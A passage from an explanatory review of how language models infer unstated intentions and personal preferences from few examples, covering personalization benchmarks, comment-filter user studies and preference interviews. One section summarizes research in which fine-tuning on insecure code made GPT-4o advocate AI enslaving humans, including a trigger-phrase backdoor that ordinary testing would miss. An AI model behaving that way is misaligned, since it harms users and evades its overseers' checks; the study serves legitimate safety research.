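Errors on questions about age would be harder to catch. After an example that gave Pushkin's year of birth, the model was asked how old the writer Lermontov was and answered "1814", the year he was born. But it still gave the ages of living writers correctly, so a user who tested the prompt only on them would not have seen the error until the first question about a dead writer.

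When Yandex rewrote the training pairs in more varied styles and contexts, both problems disappeared on the questions it had tested. This is evidence of how such errors can arise, but it comes from a few questions put to an experimental version of one model, so we can't infer how common they are. The model also hadn't yet received the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and that training may well change how it interprets questions.

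In these cases the user had a particular meaning in mind, but sometimes the user hasn't settled on one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) considers words that have several legitimate meanings, as when a parent asks whether a film is "appropriate" for their child or an employer asks for the most "qualified" applicant. In *ambiguity collapse*, a model settles on one meaning, bypassing the discussion people would normally have about it. If the employer hasn't decided how to weigh experience against talent, there is no intention for the model to misread, but the model can make that decision before the employer realizes it is needed.

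People also often settle on one meaning, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to do so to be useful. They argue that a model's choice differs from a person's because the same tendency affects an enormous number of requests, and because users may treat a polished answer as final where they would treat a colleague's answer as an opinion. When an institution such as a court settles what a word means, people can usually identify who decided and appeal the decision. The argument is conceptual and draws on illustrative cases, so it does not establish how often users would object to the chosen meaning.

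Stronger models have not made the problem go away, as the errors of even the best phone assistant on *iPrefBench* show.

### OpenAI's guidance on unstated intentions

Developers can also tell a model how to handle what users leave out. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and that they must remain faithful to human intent and oversight when they do so.

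According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what someone wants. Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) reports that models should understand an instruction's purpose before applying it. In Loupia's example, a user who has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT for a message to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The message should not reveal the pregnancy, because almost anyone would want it kept private, even though the user never asked for that.

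Context can help a model choose between interpretations that fit the examples equally well. The manager who wants claims of $250 or more flagged may have given only examples in dollars, but an assistant that has seen emails from the Tokyo office could infer that some claims may be in yen. Context can also mislead, and if the model draws the wrong conclusion from an old conversation, the user may not know that the conversation affected the result.

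*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticizes many of its new examples because the considerations in each one all point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, OpenAI has the same problem as the person with 16 reviews, whose examples all fit more than one rule.

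### When the examples retrain the model

Examples in a prompt affect only the answers that follow them. *Fine-tuning* uses examples to train the model further, which changes its prior for every later task. A narrow set of fine-tuning examples can therefore improve or worsen behavior on tasks the examples didn't cover.

Tamkin and colleagues found a useful effect of this kind when they fine-tuned davinci on four of the six AmbiBench rules and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on these new rules, and seemed to do better over the first eight sentences. Fine-tuning brought no improvement in a control experiment that used the same kinds of sentences but varied only one feature at a time, which left no ambiguity to resolve. Practice at working out which of two features matters apparently carried over to new features, though only within sentences of the same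 simple form.

Each of the 272 training examples was a whole prompt containing between four and 20 labelled sentences. At an average of 12 per prompt, that makes about 3,300 labelled sentences, far more than a non-expert would write to explain one task.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with security flaws, without any warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

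Again, the reason may be that the examples fit both "write insecure code" and the much broader "act against the user". In another version, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed, but providing it no longer betrayed the user, and the broad change in behavior did not occur. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. That model gave harmful answers to other questions only when the phrase was present, so ordinary testing would have missed the change.

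These results come from training on thousands of examples. When Betley and colleagues used only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, the effect was weaker. Someone who puts five examples in a prompt doesn't retrain the model. The risk is more relevant to a company that collects its users' corrections over several months and fine-tunes a shared model on them, because one group's narrow corrections could then change how the model treats everyone.

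### Common wishes and unusual ones

A few examples can be enough when the model has a strong prior. Someone who labels 16 reviews by sentiment probably hasn't thought about punctuation, length or capital letters. Text-davinci-002 ignored those features almost completely without being told to, so this person would get the right rule even though the examples also fit other rules. With a model that lacked this prior, the person would have to anticipate every irrelevant feature and vary it.

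A model that always picks the most common interpretation fails people who want a different one. Suppose 100 people give a model the same examples, and 90 want rule A while ten want rule B. A model that always chooses A is right for 90 people. A model that chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, in proportion to demand, is right for 82 people on average: 81 who want A and one who wants B. Always choosing A is therefore the best policy overall, even though it fails all ten people who want B.

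"Unusual" here means unusual in the training data, and a meaning that is unusual there can be common among users. Millions of people speak Indian English, and many of them use "revert" to mean "reply". If a model has learned mostly from text in which "revert" means "undo", these speakers have to work harder than other users to get the same result.

People whose wishes are unusual also have more trouble correcting the model. Si and colleagues found that changing the prompt worked best when the model was already biased toward the intended rule or had no strong bias, and worst when it was strongly biased toward another rule. The people who most need to correct a model may therefore need to give it the most evidence, and they have to work out which evidence to give. They are not always the same people, because someone's wishes can be ordinary in nine tasks and unusual in the tenth. That person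 has seen a few examples work nine times and has little reason to check the tenth task more carefully.

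## Do models personalized from a few examples carry a preference into new situations?

*Personalization* adapts a model's behavior to one user's preferences, and people with unusual preferences have the most to gain from it. Typically, the user picks their favorite of two or more answers to each of several questions, and the system must then apply what it has learned to new questions. Someone who picks the plainer of two explanations of inflation might want plain explanations of everything, or only of economics. Personalized models usually do better than a model that treats everyone alike, but the gains are often small in tests with real people, and few studies test whether a preference carries over to a different subject.

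### From choices to a personal model

The simplest method is to put the user's past choices in the prompt and let the model find the pattern. Small models can do this badly. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gave two small language models 50 choices by a simulated user and asked which of four answers to a new question that user would prefer. The better model was right 30.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the format, which required the models to reply with an option's number. When a small model wrote its own answers instead, including past choices in the prompt did make those answers more personal.

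Another method turns the choices into a written profile. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this with 5 to 15 comparisons. For each pair of answers, a language model predicts which one the user prefers and explains why. The model then writes a description of the user from the explanations that led to correct predictions, and adds the most informative of the original comparisons. In *POPI* (2025), one model writes a summary of the user's preferences and another answers new questions from it. A profile is short and people can read it, but the model that writes it must choose one interpretation of the examples. If it writes "prefers plain language", the model that answers from the summary gets no indication that every example was about economics.

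The third method gives each answer a score, made up of several dimensions that all users share and weights that belong to one user:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and φ₁ to φ_K rate the answer on dimensions such as humor or formality. The weights w₁ to w_K describe how much this user cares about each dimension, and a negative weight means dislike. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that the user prefers A to B:

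P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In FaST, GPT-4o reads the questions and possible answers, without seeing anyone's choices, and proposes 20 dimensions for rating the answers. A small language model then rates every answer from 1 to 5 on each dimension. The software finds the 20 weights that make the user's choices most probable. Fitting the weights for eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor. Finally, a language model writes several answers to each question, the software ranks them by the user's weighted score, and the model trains on the ranking.

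### Long and formal

Suppose a user compares pairs of answers, and in every pair one answer is both longer and more formal than the other, by one point on each dimension. The user keeps choosing the long, formal answer. The difference in score is always w_length + w_formality, so if the user always picks the higher-scoring answer, the choices show only that

w_length + w_formality > 0

Now the system has to choose between a long, casual answer and a short, formal one. The difference in score is w_length − w_formality, and the user's choices don't show whether that is positive or negative. Here are three users who fit the same data:

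| Weight on length | Weight on formality | Chance of choosing long and formal over short and casual | Chance of choosing long and casual over short and formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| −1 | 3 | 88% | 2% |

The first user dislikes formality but accepts it to get detail. The third user dislikes long answers. Their weights have the same sum, so they are equally likely to make any given series of choices between these pairs. We could not tell them apart even with a thousand more pairs of the same kind.

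The software still has to set the weights somehow. If it adjusts them a little after each example, as many programs do, each of these examples moves both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this method, called *meta reward modeling*, in which the starting weights come from training on other users. If those users cared more about length than formality, the system would give the new user long, casual answers. Other people's preferences would then determine which feature the system favored, even though it appeared to have learned from this user's choices.

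The more dimensions a model has, the more a few examples can leave undecided. Ten choices between two answers contain at most ten independent differences, so they leave at least ten independent combinations of FaST's 20 weights undetermined. FaST's questionnaires offer three or four answers to each question, which gives two or three differences per question. Ten such questions could be enough to determine all 20 weights, but only if the answers vary in sufficiently different ways. If the detailed answers are also the serious ones, the system still can't tell which of the two qualities the user prefers.

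Another version allows for some of this uncertainty. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, lower the system's confidence when the dimensions disagree about which answer is better. They replace the difference in score with

m / √(1 + πv/8)

where m is the weighted average of the differences on each dimension and v is their variance. Suppose two dimensions have equal weight. If answer A is one point ahead on both, m is 1 and v is 0, and the system gives A a 73% chance. If A is three points ahead on one dimension and one point behind on the other, m is still 1 but v is 4, and the chance falls to 65%. On PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of chatbot answers, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a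 model that ignored differences between users.

### What the choices add

The table compares how well personalized scoring and a baseline predict which answer a user prefers. For FaST, the baseline is a conventional scoring model trained on the same user's choices. For the other two methods, the baseline is one model shared by all users, and their results are for people whose choices were not used in the original training.

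| Method | Examples per user | Whose preferences | Baseline | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaST (Thonet and colleagues) | 50 choices among four answers | 8 simulated users | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| FaST (Thonet and colleagues) | 64 choices among three actions | 10 fantasy characters | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| Meta reward modeling (Cai and colleagues) | About 3 conversations | Participants in PRISM | 64.2% | 65.2% |
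| Meta reward modeling (Cai and colleagues) | 50 comparisons | People who rated summaries of Reddit posts | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Variational reward factorization (Lee and colleagues) | A few conversations | Participants in PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different underlying models, but for real people, personalization added between one and two percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the underlying model, since Cai and colleagues got their best results with a newer one than most of the comparison methods used. With the older model, their method scored 64.9% on PRISM, less than a percentage point above the baseline. They also found that most earlier personalization methods did no better on PRISM than the shared model.

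Simulated users can make the same kind of method look much stronger. On the PersonalLLM dataset, variational reward factorization was 95.1% accurate for new users with very diverse preferences, compared with 90.5% for a shared model. But Thonet and colleagues point out that PersonalLLM's users are weighted combinations of existing scoring models. The method's assumption that a person's preferences are a weighted sum is therefore true by construction on this dataset.

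FaST's simulated users are also simple. The eight who wanted questions explained in a particular style cover every combination of three either-or traits: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. This may be why 16 choices worked almost as well as 50. GPT-4o generated the candidate answers and labeled which one each user preferred, so the test measures how well the system matches GPT-4o's labels for such a person.

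One of the fantasy characters shows how a weighted sum can go beyond the examples. Grog, an aggressive barbarian, had to choose among actions that were mostly too polite for him. A language model rated the actions he "chose" at 2.9 out of 5 for how well they suited his character, and the actions that FaST later wrote for him at 3.3. If someone always picks the most aggressive option available, a positive weight on aggression can lead the system to write something more aggressive than any of the options. That is what a user like Grog wants, but it would be a mistake for someone who wanted only a little more aggression than the average option.

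### One example or eight

*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *LatentPersonal*, a method that can personalize a language model from as little as one example. The researchers first train a set of adjustments to the model on data from many users. For a new user, a small network converts that person's examples into 16 numbers, which set the strength of each adjustment. The language model needs no further training.

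Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, then scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how well its content suited the user. The table compares LatentPersonal with putting the examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | No examples | One, in the prompt | One, LatentPersonal | Eight, in the prompt | Eight, LatentPersonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 3.57 | 3.85 | 5.95 | 5.52 | 6.24 |
| PersonaMem | 5.01 | 4.87 | 6.14 | 6.39 | 6.42 |
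| Persona-Iterative-Responses | 4.08 | 4.19 | 4.38 | 6.51 | 6.58 |
| PRISM | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.79 |

With one example, LatentPersonal raised the score by more than two points on HiCUPID but only a tenth of a point on PRISM. Chen and colleagues trained a separate version for each dataset and tested it on new users from that dataset. Some of the large gain on HiCUPID may therefore come from learning what good answers in that dataset have in common, which would help with any of its users. This can't explain the whole gain, because answers became less suitable when the researchers swapped in another user's 16 numbers. With eight examples, the ordinary prompt scored almost as high as LatentPersonal on PersonaMem and Persona-Iterative-Responses and slightly higher on PRISM, but still much lower on HiCUPID.

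### Can a small model describe a person?

A written profile helps only if the model that writes it identifies something particular about the user. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WikiPersonas* with simulations of 50 famous people, whose views are documented well enough to check. They gave Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, some of a person's questions and preferred answers, and asked it to describe that person's background and preferences. They compared the description with a reference profile that GPT-4 had written when given the person's identity.

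Zephyr's descriptions scored 0.23 against the right person's profile and 0.22 against a random person's, on a measure of shared words from 0 to 1. They contained almost nothing specific to the individual. GPT-4 did somewhat better from the same examples, scoring 0.29 and 0.26. This measure is crude, since a description can be accurate in different words, but that probably doesn't explain why Zephyr's two scores were so close.

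Adding Zephyr's descriptions to its prompt improved its predictions only slightly. Even the reference profiles, which helped most, did not improve its predictions for the people it predicted worst. Profiles became useful when Tang and colleagues trained one model on many people's preferences with each person's profile attached, so that it could learn how to use a profile. That model also did better with people it had not been trained on, especially on topics where people disagree.

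Other results are more favorable to profiles. In a preliminary experiment with PRISM, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a model predicted people's ratings more accurately when it first inferred a profile of the user. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) gives models a finished profile and finds that larger models adapt their answers to it better. A small model can therefore fail either by writing an empty profile or by making poor use of a good one.

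### A preference on a new subject

In most of these tests, the new questions closely resemble the examples. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested preferences that were further from the examples. They created 100 synthetic users, each with ten preferences that came up in conversations with an assistant and three *generalized preferences* that never came up but that one could infer from the other ten. For example, someone who prefers cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want natural cleaning supplies.

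The models had to infer the original preferences from what users said about their experiences over several conversations, with about 35,000 tokens of unrelated talk mixed in. They then answered open-ended questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers. The models did worse on generalized preferences than on the original ones. For most of them, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences raised their scores on generalized preferences above what they had scored on the original ones without it. Much of these models' difficulty therefore came from not using what users had told them unless reminded. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved with the reminder, but their scores on generalized preferences stayed below their scores on the original ones.

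However, a model is sometimes right not to extend a preference to a new situation. Someone might buy cruelty-free cosmetics because a friend recommended the brand, but want the strongest bleach available, whether or not it is cruelty-free. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate the users and their preferences, so a model does well if it extends a preference the way GPT-4.1 would. The researchers describe the benchmark as a controlled diagnostic test rather than a full simulation of real users, and they ran each test only once.

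Their study also found that the models did well on multiple-choice questions, but much less well when they had to say whether a single option from the same set suited the user. A model could answer some multiple-choice questions without knowing anything about the user. For example, if a user dislikes seafood, three of the four options might contain it, and the model could simply pick the one that differs from the rest.

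The best style for a person can also depend on the subject. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulated students who preferred different teaching styles for different questions. The system chose among six styles and learned from comparisons during the session. On new students and topics, it removed 44–48% of the excess regret from choosing at random, where regret measures how far the chosen styles fall short of the best ones for that student. This is progress on new topics, although simulated students may be more consistent than human ones.

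In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models from the GPT-5 family were right only 40–55% of the time about preferences that users had implied but not stated. Across all the models tested, accuracy was lower when a preference went against the stereotype for that kind of person. A model that relies on stereotypes can seem to have learned from someone's examples when it would have made the same guess without them.

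### Which tastes are general?

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of phone screens designed by language models, such as login pages and media players. On average, two people chose the same screen only 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Thirteen of them then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had divided the group almost evenly. They stuck with their original choice 92.7% of the time, so most of the disagreements were not careless clicks. The researchers counted how often each person gave certain reasons, divided the design requests in half, and checked whether people who gave a reason often in one half also did so in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions in both halves.

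| What people's reasons were about | Correlation between the two halves | People with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Readability or visual polish | 0.92 | 13 |
| Simple or complete screens | 0.84 | 13 |
| More or less imagery | 0.68 | 11 |
| Light or dark colors | 0.53 | 7 |

A person's emphasis on readability seems fairly general, while a liking for dark colors may depend more on the screen. If a user picks three dark screens that are also easy to read, the system would do better to carry over the readability than the color. Few people took part, and the table records their stated reasons, which may not fully explain their choices. But it suggests that a system should learn from earlier users which preferences carry over to new situations, as well as which ones are common.

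### Where a household robot went wrong

In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) used real people's preferences to test personalization on new tasks. They interviewed five adults aged 65 to 85, covering 74 to 85 household tasks with each person, such as watering plants or pouring oil into a pan. For each task, participants said whether they wanted a robot to do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone. They also explained why and said whether their choice depended on the circumstances.

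The researchers' system first uses GPT-4 to rate how well each part of a task fits concepts such as "fragile" or "mundane". A small network, trained only on one person's feedback, then uses these ratings to predict what that person wants. If someone doesn't want the robot to cook pasta because they are particular about food, the system can infer that the robot shouldn't cook their omelet either.

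After feedback on 40 tasks, the system was correct on 71% of the tasks it had not been trained on. It was correct 16% more often than GPT-4 with the same feedback in its prompt, and 54% more often than a system of explicit rules, most of which never applied to a new task. Accuracy fell to 64% when the system was not trained on the reasons people included in their feedback.

Patel and Chernova also examined the failures:

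- **Wrong ratings.** GPT-4 decided that a pot involves an open flame, so the system wouldn't let the robot put pots away.
- **Different meanings.** One person who was particular about cooking wanted to mix cake batter themselves, while another was happy to leave it to the robot. A shared rating of how far "particular about food" applies to cake batter can't suit both.
- **Missing details.** One person was happy for the robot to pour oil into a pan on the stove but never wanted it to turn the stove on. The system's description listed the stove as an object in both tasks, without recording what the robot would do with it.
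- **Rare combinations.** Another person didn't mind the robot putting clothes away, except when they were standing in the narrow space by the closet.
- **No example.** One person wanted the robot to leave their pet alone, but the system had not trained on either of the tasks that involved grooming it.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4's ratings with ones based on participants' own explanations, accuracy rose to 89%, so most of the errors came from the shared concepts rather than too few examples. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't have given the system information about what the robot does with the stove, but one example about the pet might have been enough to protect it.

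Most of the system's errors were tasks left undone, which the person would probably notice. But in 9% of cases, it would have had the robot do something the person had wanted to prevent. These were answers to imagined scenarios, and five people are too few to estimate how common each kind of error would be.

### The people an average hides

Average accuracy can look acceptable even when a method does worse than guessing for some users, so Cai and colleagues also reported results for the people their method served worst. On PRISM, the bottom tenth of users had an average accuracy of about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, although the researchers had designed the method to give such users extra weight in training. Earlier methods did even worse.

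This figure may partly reflect chance, because the bottom tenth of any group will include people who were merely unlucky. If the method were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. So the PRISM result doesn't show that the method systematically mispredicts these people's preferences. Luck matters much less in the Reddit data, where each person supplied well over a thousand test comparisons. The earlier methods' accuracy still dropped sharply there for the users whose preferences were hardest to predict.

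A system might misread someone because the shared dimensions leave out what that person cares about. Tang and colleagues argue that no fixed list can cover human preferences, which include things as specific as liking basketball more than tennis. The system can also attribute a preference to the wrong dimension when the right one is missing from the list. Suppose a user likes answers with a worked example, and the system rates only length and formality. Answers with worked examples are usually longer, so the system gives length a high weight and predicts the user's choices well. It may then write long answers without examples. A longer list makes this less likely, but the system then needs more of the user's choices to estimate the weights.

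### Results that users judged themselves

The human check on a benchmark is sometimes very small. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), simulated people preferred the model adapted to them in all six comparisons. But only one human tested how the method responded to different preferences, and that was one of the paper's authors, playing two roles.

Larger studies with real users offer encouraging but limited evidence. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) had people make 5 to 20 comparisons and then judge the results without knowing which method had produced them. Its method consistently beat a simpler way of choosing. But the comparisons and the final result concerned the same request, so the study tested how quickly a system can find a good answer, not whether the preference carries into new situations. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026),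 participants preferred a personalized assistant's response to an ordinary one in 62% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that learning from many simulated people can reveal which dimensions matter, such as timing and independence, but can't fully determine how each user wants them applied.

Peng and colleagues' final experiment comes closest to answering this question. Twelve new users each made eight comparisons, which took two or three minutes. The system described each user as a mixture of the 20 earlier participants, giving more weight to those who had made similar choices. When a user asked for a new screen, the system generated several versions and ranked them by how those earlier participants had judged similar-looking designs. The 12 users preferred these screens to those from every other method, including one that followed each user's own written description of their preferences.

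A preference learned from eight choices carried over to screens that hadn't existed when the user made them. But these were all phone screens, and the users' tastes had to resemble some blend of the tastes of 20 people who had studied or worked in design. Neither this experiment nor the household-robot study had people use a system over time that applied a preference from one kind of task to another, such as from designing a screen to wording an email. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed real users of personalized models over time, but it deliberately avoided the issue by telling the models not to speculate about users beyond the information provided.

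## Do rules, instructions or interviews specify better than examples?

People can also put what they want into words, either as an exact rule or as an instruction in ordinary language. Suppose someone wants to keep threats out of the comments under their videos. Each way of specifying this leaves a different question open:

| Method | What the person provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | "I'll find you and shoot you" marked "remove", and "Great video" marked "keep" | Which rule to follow: remove threats, angry comments or anything containing "shoot" |
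| A rule | Remove comments that contain "shoot" or "kill" | Which exceptions to make, such as "Where did you shoot this?" |
| An instruction | "Remove threats" | What the words mean, for instance whether "That senator will get what's coming" is a threat |

Software can apply a keyword rule in only one way, so the version space has a single member. That member may still be the wrong rule, because the person has to think of every exception in advance. A filter that blocks comments containing "shot" can look perfect until a viewer asks where a video was shot.

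An instruction can narrow the version space in ways that a few examples may not. "Remove threats" excludes any rule about a comment's length, which examples would exclude only if the person happened to vary the length. But the instruction works only if the system counts the same comments as threats that the person would.

### Three ways to build a filter

Wang and colleagues compared these methods in their study of personal comment filters. The 37 participants, most of them undergraduates, imagined that their videos about gun control had gone viral. Each person first marked 100 real YouTube comments as ones to keep or remove, which later served as the test. On average, they wanted to remove 35. They then built a filter with each of three tools, in random order, spending 15 minutes on each:

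- With the labelling tool, they marked more comments "keep" or "remove", and a simple learning program trained on their answers. The tool kept showing them the comments it was least certain about.
- With the rule tool, they listed words or phrases that a comment had to contain for the filter to remove it, and could add exceptions. The tool suggested similar phrases and could match variant spellings.
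- With the prompting tool, they described a type of unwanted comment in ordinary language and could include sample comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 then applied the description.

The table compares the finished filters with those made by labelling. Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted to remove, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

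| Compared with labelling | Rules | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 points lower | 0.3 points lower |
| Precision | 9.7 points higher* | 7.4 points higher |
| Recall | 2.7 points lower | 20.5 points higher* |
| F-score (0 to 1) | 0.04 higher | 0.14 higher* |

Prompting also had a significantly higher F-score than rules, by about 0.11. It may seem odd that the three methods were almost equally accurate when prompting caught so many more unwanted comments. But a filter that removes more comments also makes more false alarms. Suppose someone wants to remove 35 of 100 comments. One filter removes 28, of which 14 are unwanted, and another removes 42, of which 21 are unwanted. Both classify 65 comments correctly, although the second catches 60% of the unwanted ones and the first only 40%. (A filter that removed nothing would also be 65% accurate.)

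Prompting was therefore the best method for someone who mainly wants unwanted comments gone. One participant would rather lose a few harmless comments than see the bad ones. Another worried about an echo chamber and might well prefer a filter that removes less.

Prompting was also quick, with participants reaching 95% of their best F-score within five minutes on average. Filters made with rules caught more and more unwanted comments throughout the 15 minutes, and prompting's lead over them in F-score shrank from 0.16 at five minutes to 0.11 at the end. Participants read 53 comments on average while prompting, compared with 127 while writing rules and 133 while labelling. Reading fewer comments matters when they are abusive and the person is building the filter to avoid them.

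Prompting does better mainly because a few words can name a whole category. One participant said that a rule might need all 1,000 words they didn't want to see, while ten would be enough for the language model to recognize the kind of word they meant. Labelling depends on which comments turn up. Another participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label.

However, the three tools also used different software to apply what people specified. GPT-4 read the prompts, while the labels trained a much simpler program. The experiment fairly compares tools that people might use, but it can't show how much of prompting's lead came from using words and how much from GPT-4, which might also have learned more from the labels than the simpler program did.

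### Why labelling felt easiest

Participants found labelling significantly less demanding and frustrating than the other two methods, even though the resulting filters caught fewer unwanted comments than the prompted ones. Many knew at once whether they disliked a comment but could not easily say what the ones they disliked had in common. One participant trusted an algorithm more than themselves to find the pattern. To write a prompt, participants had to turn their reactions into a general description, see how GPT-4 interpreted it, and then reword it.

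People who already had a clear, general preference found prompting easiest. For them, labelling meant making dozens of small decisions to convey something they could have said in a sentence. One of them saw the risk of hidden misgeneralization, and asked what would happen if all the comments they labelled happened to contain the word "Texas". Rules were easiest when the preference concerned a particular topic, such as a bombing that someone found too distressing to read about. When participants ranked the three tools for real use, no tool ranked significantly higher than the others.

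### Why the filters were hard to improve

All three methods made it hard to correct a filter without creating new mistakes. With labelling, participants couldn't tell which of their labels had caused an error, so they could only add more. With rules, they could see which phrase had caused a comment to be removed, but often couldn't fix the rule because the same phrase was abusive in one comment and harmless in another. One participant tried to remove attacks on organizations by combining a list of insults with a list of words for organizations. The rule could check that a comment contained both, but not that the insult was aimed at the organization.

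GPT-4 often applied the words in prompts more broadly than participants intended. Participants struggled to separate mild insults from seriously harmful ones, or real threats from comments that merely used the word "shoot". Sometimes they couldn't explain the result. One filter removed "Jessica is the best", and another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, but the filter still let it through. Precision mostly stopped improving, partly because participants found it easier to add new types of unwanted comment than to make an existing description more exact.

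Participants responded by borrowing from the other methods. Some listed specific insults in the prompt so that GPT-4 would not generalize beyond them, and many added sample comments when they couldn't describe a distinction.

Some of these difficulties are probably out of date. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and had it judge ten comments at a time to keep waiting times short. A current model would be much less likely to overlook a comment in its prompt. But no model can determine from the word "extreme" alone which comments a particular person considers extreme.

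### Letting people choose which mistake to fix

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) tried to make this kind of refinement easier in *Promptimizer*. The user writes a short description, then labels 20 comments chosen by the system. The system prioritizes comments on which the language model gives different answers when asked five times, because these may reveal an ambiguity in the description. It then uses the labels to write a prompt with an overall description, a list of things to catch and a list of things to leave alone.

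When the filter makes mistakes, the user can pick one and explain what went wrong, or review groups of mistakes that seem to have the same cause. The language model then proposes changes. Each change must add or edit a single item in one of the two lists, so the user can understand it before accepting it.

The researchers tested the system with 16 students, recruited as social-media users rather than as non-programmers. Each student refined a filter for either political hate speech or stories about food and culture. For comparison, an automatic method revised the same starting filter using only the student's original labels. All 16 preferred guiding the changes themselves, and they rated the results easier to understand and more accurate. But on 100 comments that each student labelled, the two methods performed about equally well.

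This gap has two plausible explanations. The students may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which would barely change the score on a test that counts every comment equally. Or they may have liked the result because they had worked on it. The first explanation is less convincing for the several students who simply chose the first mistake they saw. However, the system did let people change their minds. One student relabelled some comments during refinement, while the automatic method kept following the old labels.

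Wang and colleagues also gave the system to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, for purposes ranging from blocking scams to finding ideas for new videos. One creator thought he knew what he wanted until he had to label comments, and said, "I actually realized I myself don't have very clearly formed preferences." Six of the ten were interested in using the system after the study. The field study shows that people could make filters they found useful, but without a comparison group it can't show that they would have done worse with another tool.

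Some filters failed because the system lacked information. Two creators wanted filters that depended on what happened in a video, but the model received only the text of the comments. Another wanted to catch personal attacks on herself, but her filter also caught two viewers insulting each other. Better wording or more examples can't fix this kind of error, just as they couldn't teach the robot Simon a rule about a feature it did not register.

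### When the model asks the questions

A model can also interview the user, so the user doesn't have to think of every relevant case. Li and colleagues tested this with 388 people, each of whom spent up to five minutes specifying a preference using one method. The person and GPT-4 then separately judged the same new cases.

| Task | New cases | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Which online articles would you like to read? | 16 articles | 183 |
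| When is it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread? | 28 situations | 121 |
| What looks like a valid email address? | 54 strings of text | 84 |

GPT-4 interviewed some participants by inventing cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences without help. For the articles task, the researchers also tested having participants label articles, chosen either at random or to cover a range of subjects.

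Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, with extra credit for learning quickly. If GPT-4 gave an 80% chance that someone would like an article, the method scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. Open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling or written descriptions on the articles task. They also beat written descriptions on the email address task and roughly matched them on the task about stealing bread. In the 2023 version of the paper, interviews beat written descriptions in six of ten settings on the final score alone, and in seven when speed counted too. By the end of the five minutes, the interviews' advantage was often no longer statistically significant, so much of their benefit was in learning faster.

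Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. The questions also raised points they hadn't considered, more often about email addresses and stealing bread than about articles. The researchers found no sign that the interviews had changed how participants judged the test cases.

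People who wrote their own descriptions tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those describing their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For those describing their views on stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On the email task, GPT-4 predicted people's answers slightly less well with their written descriptions than with no information about them, although the difference may be noise.

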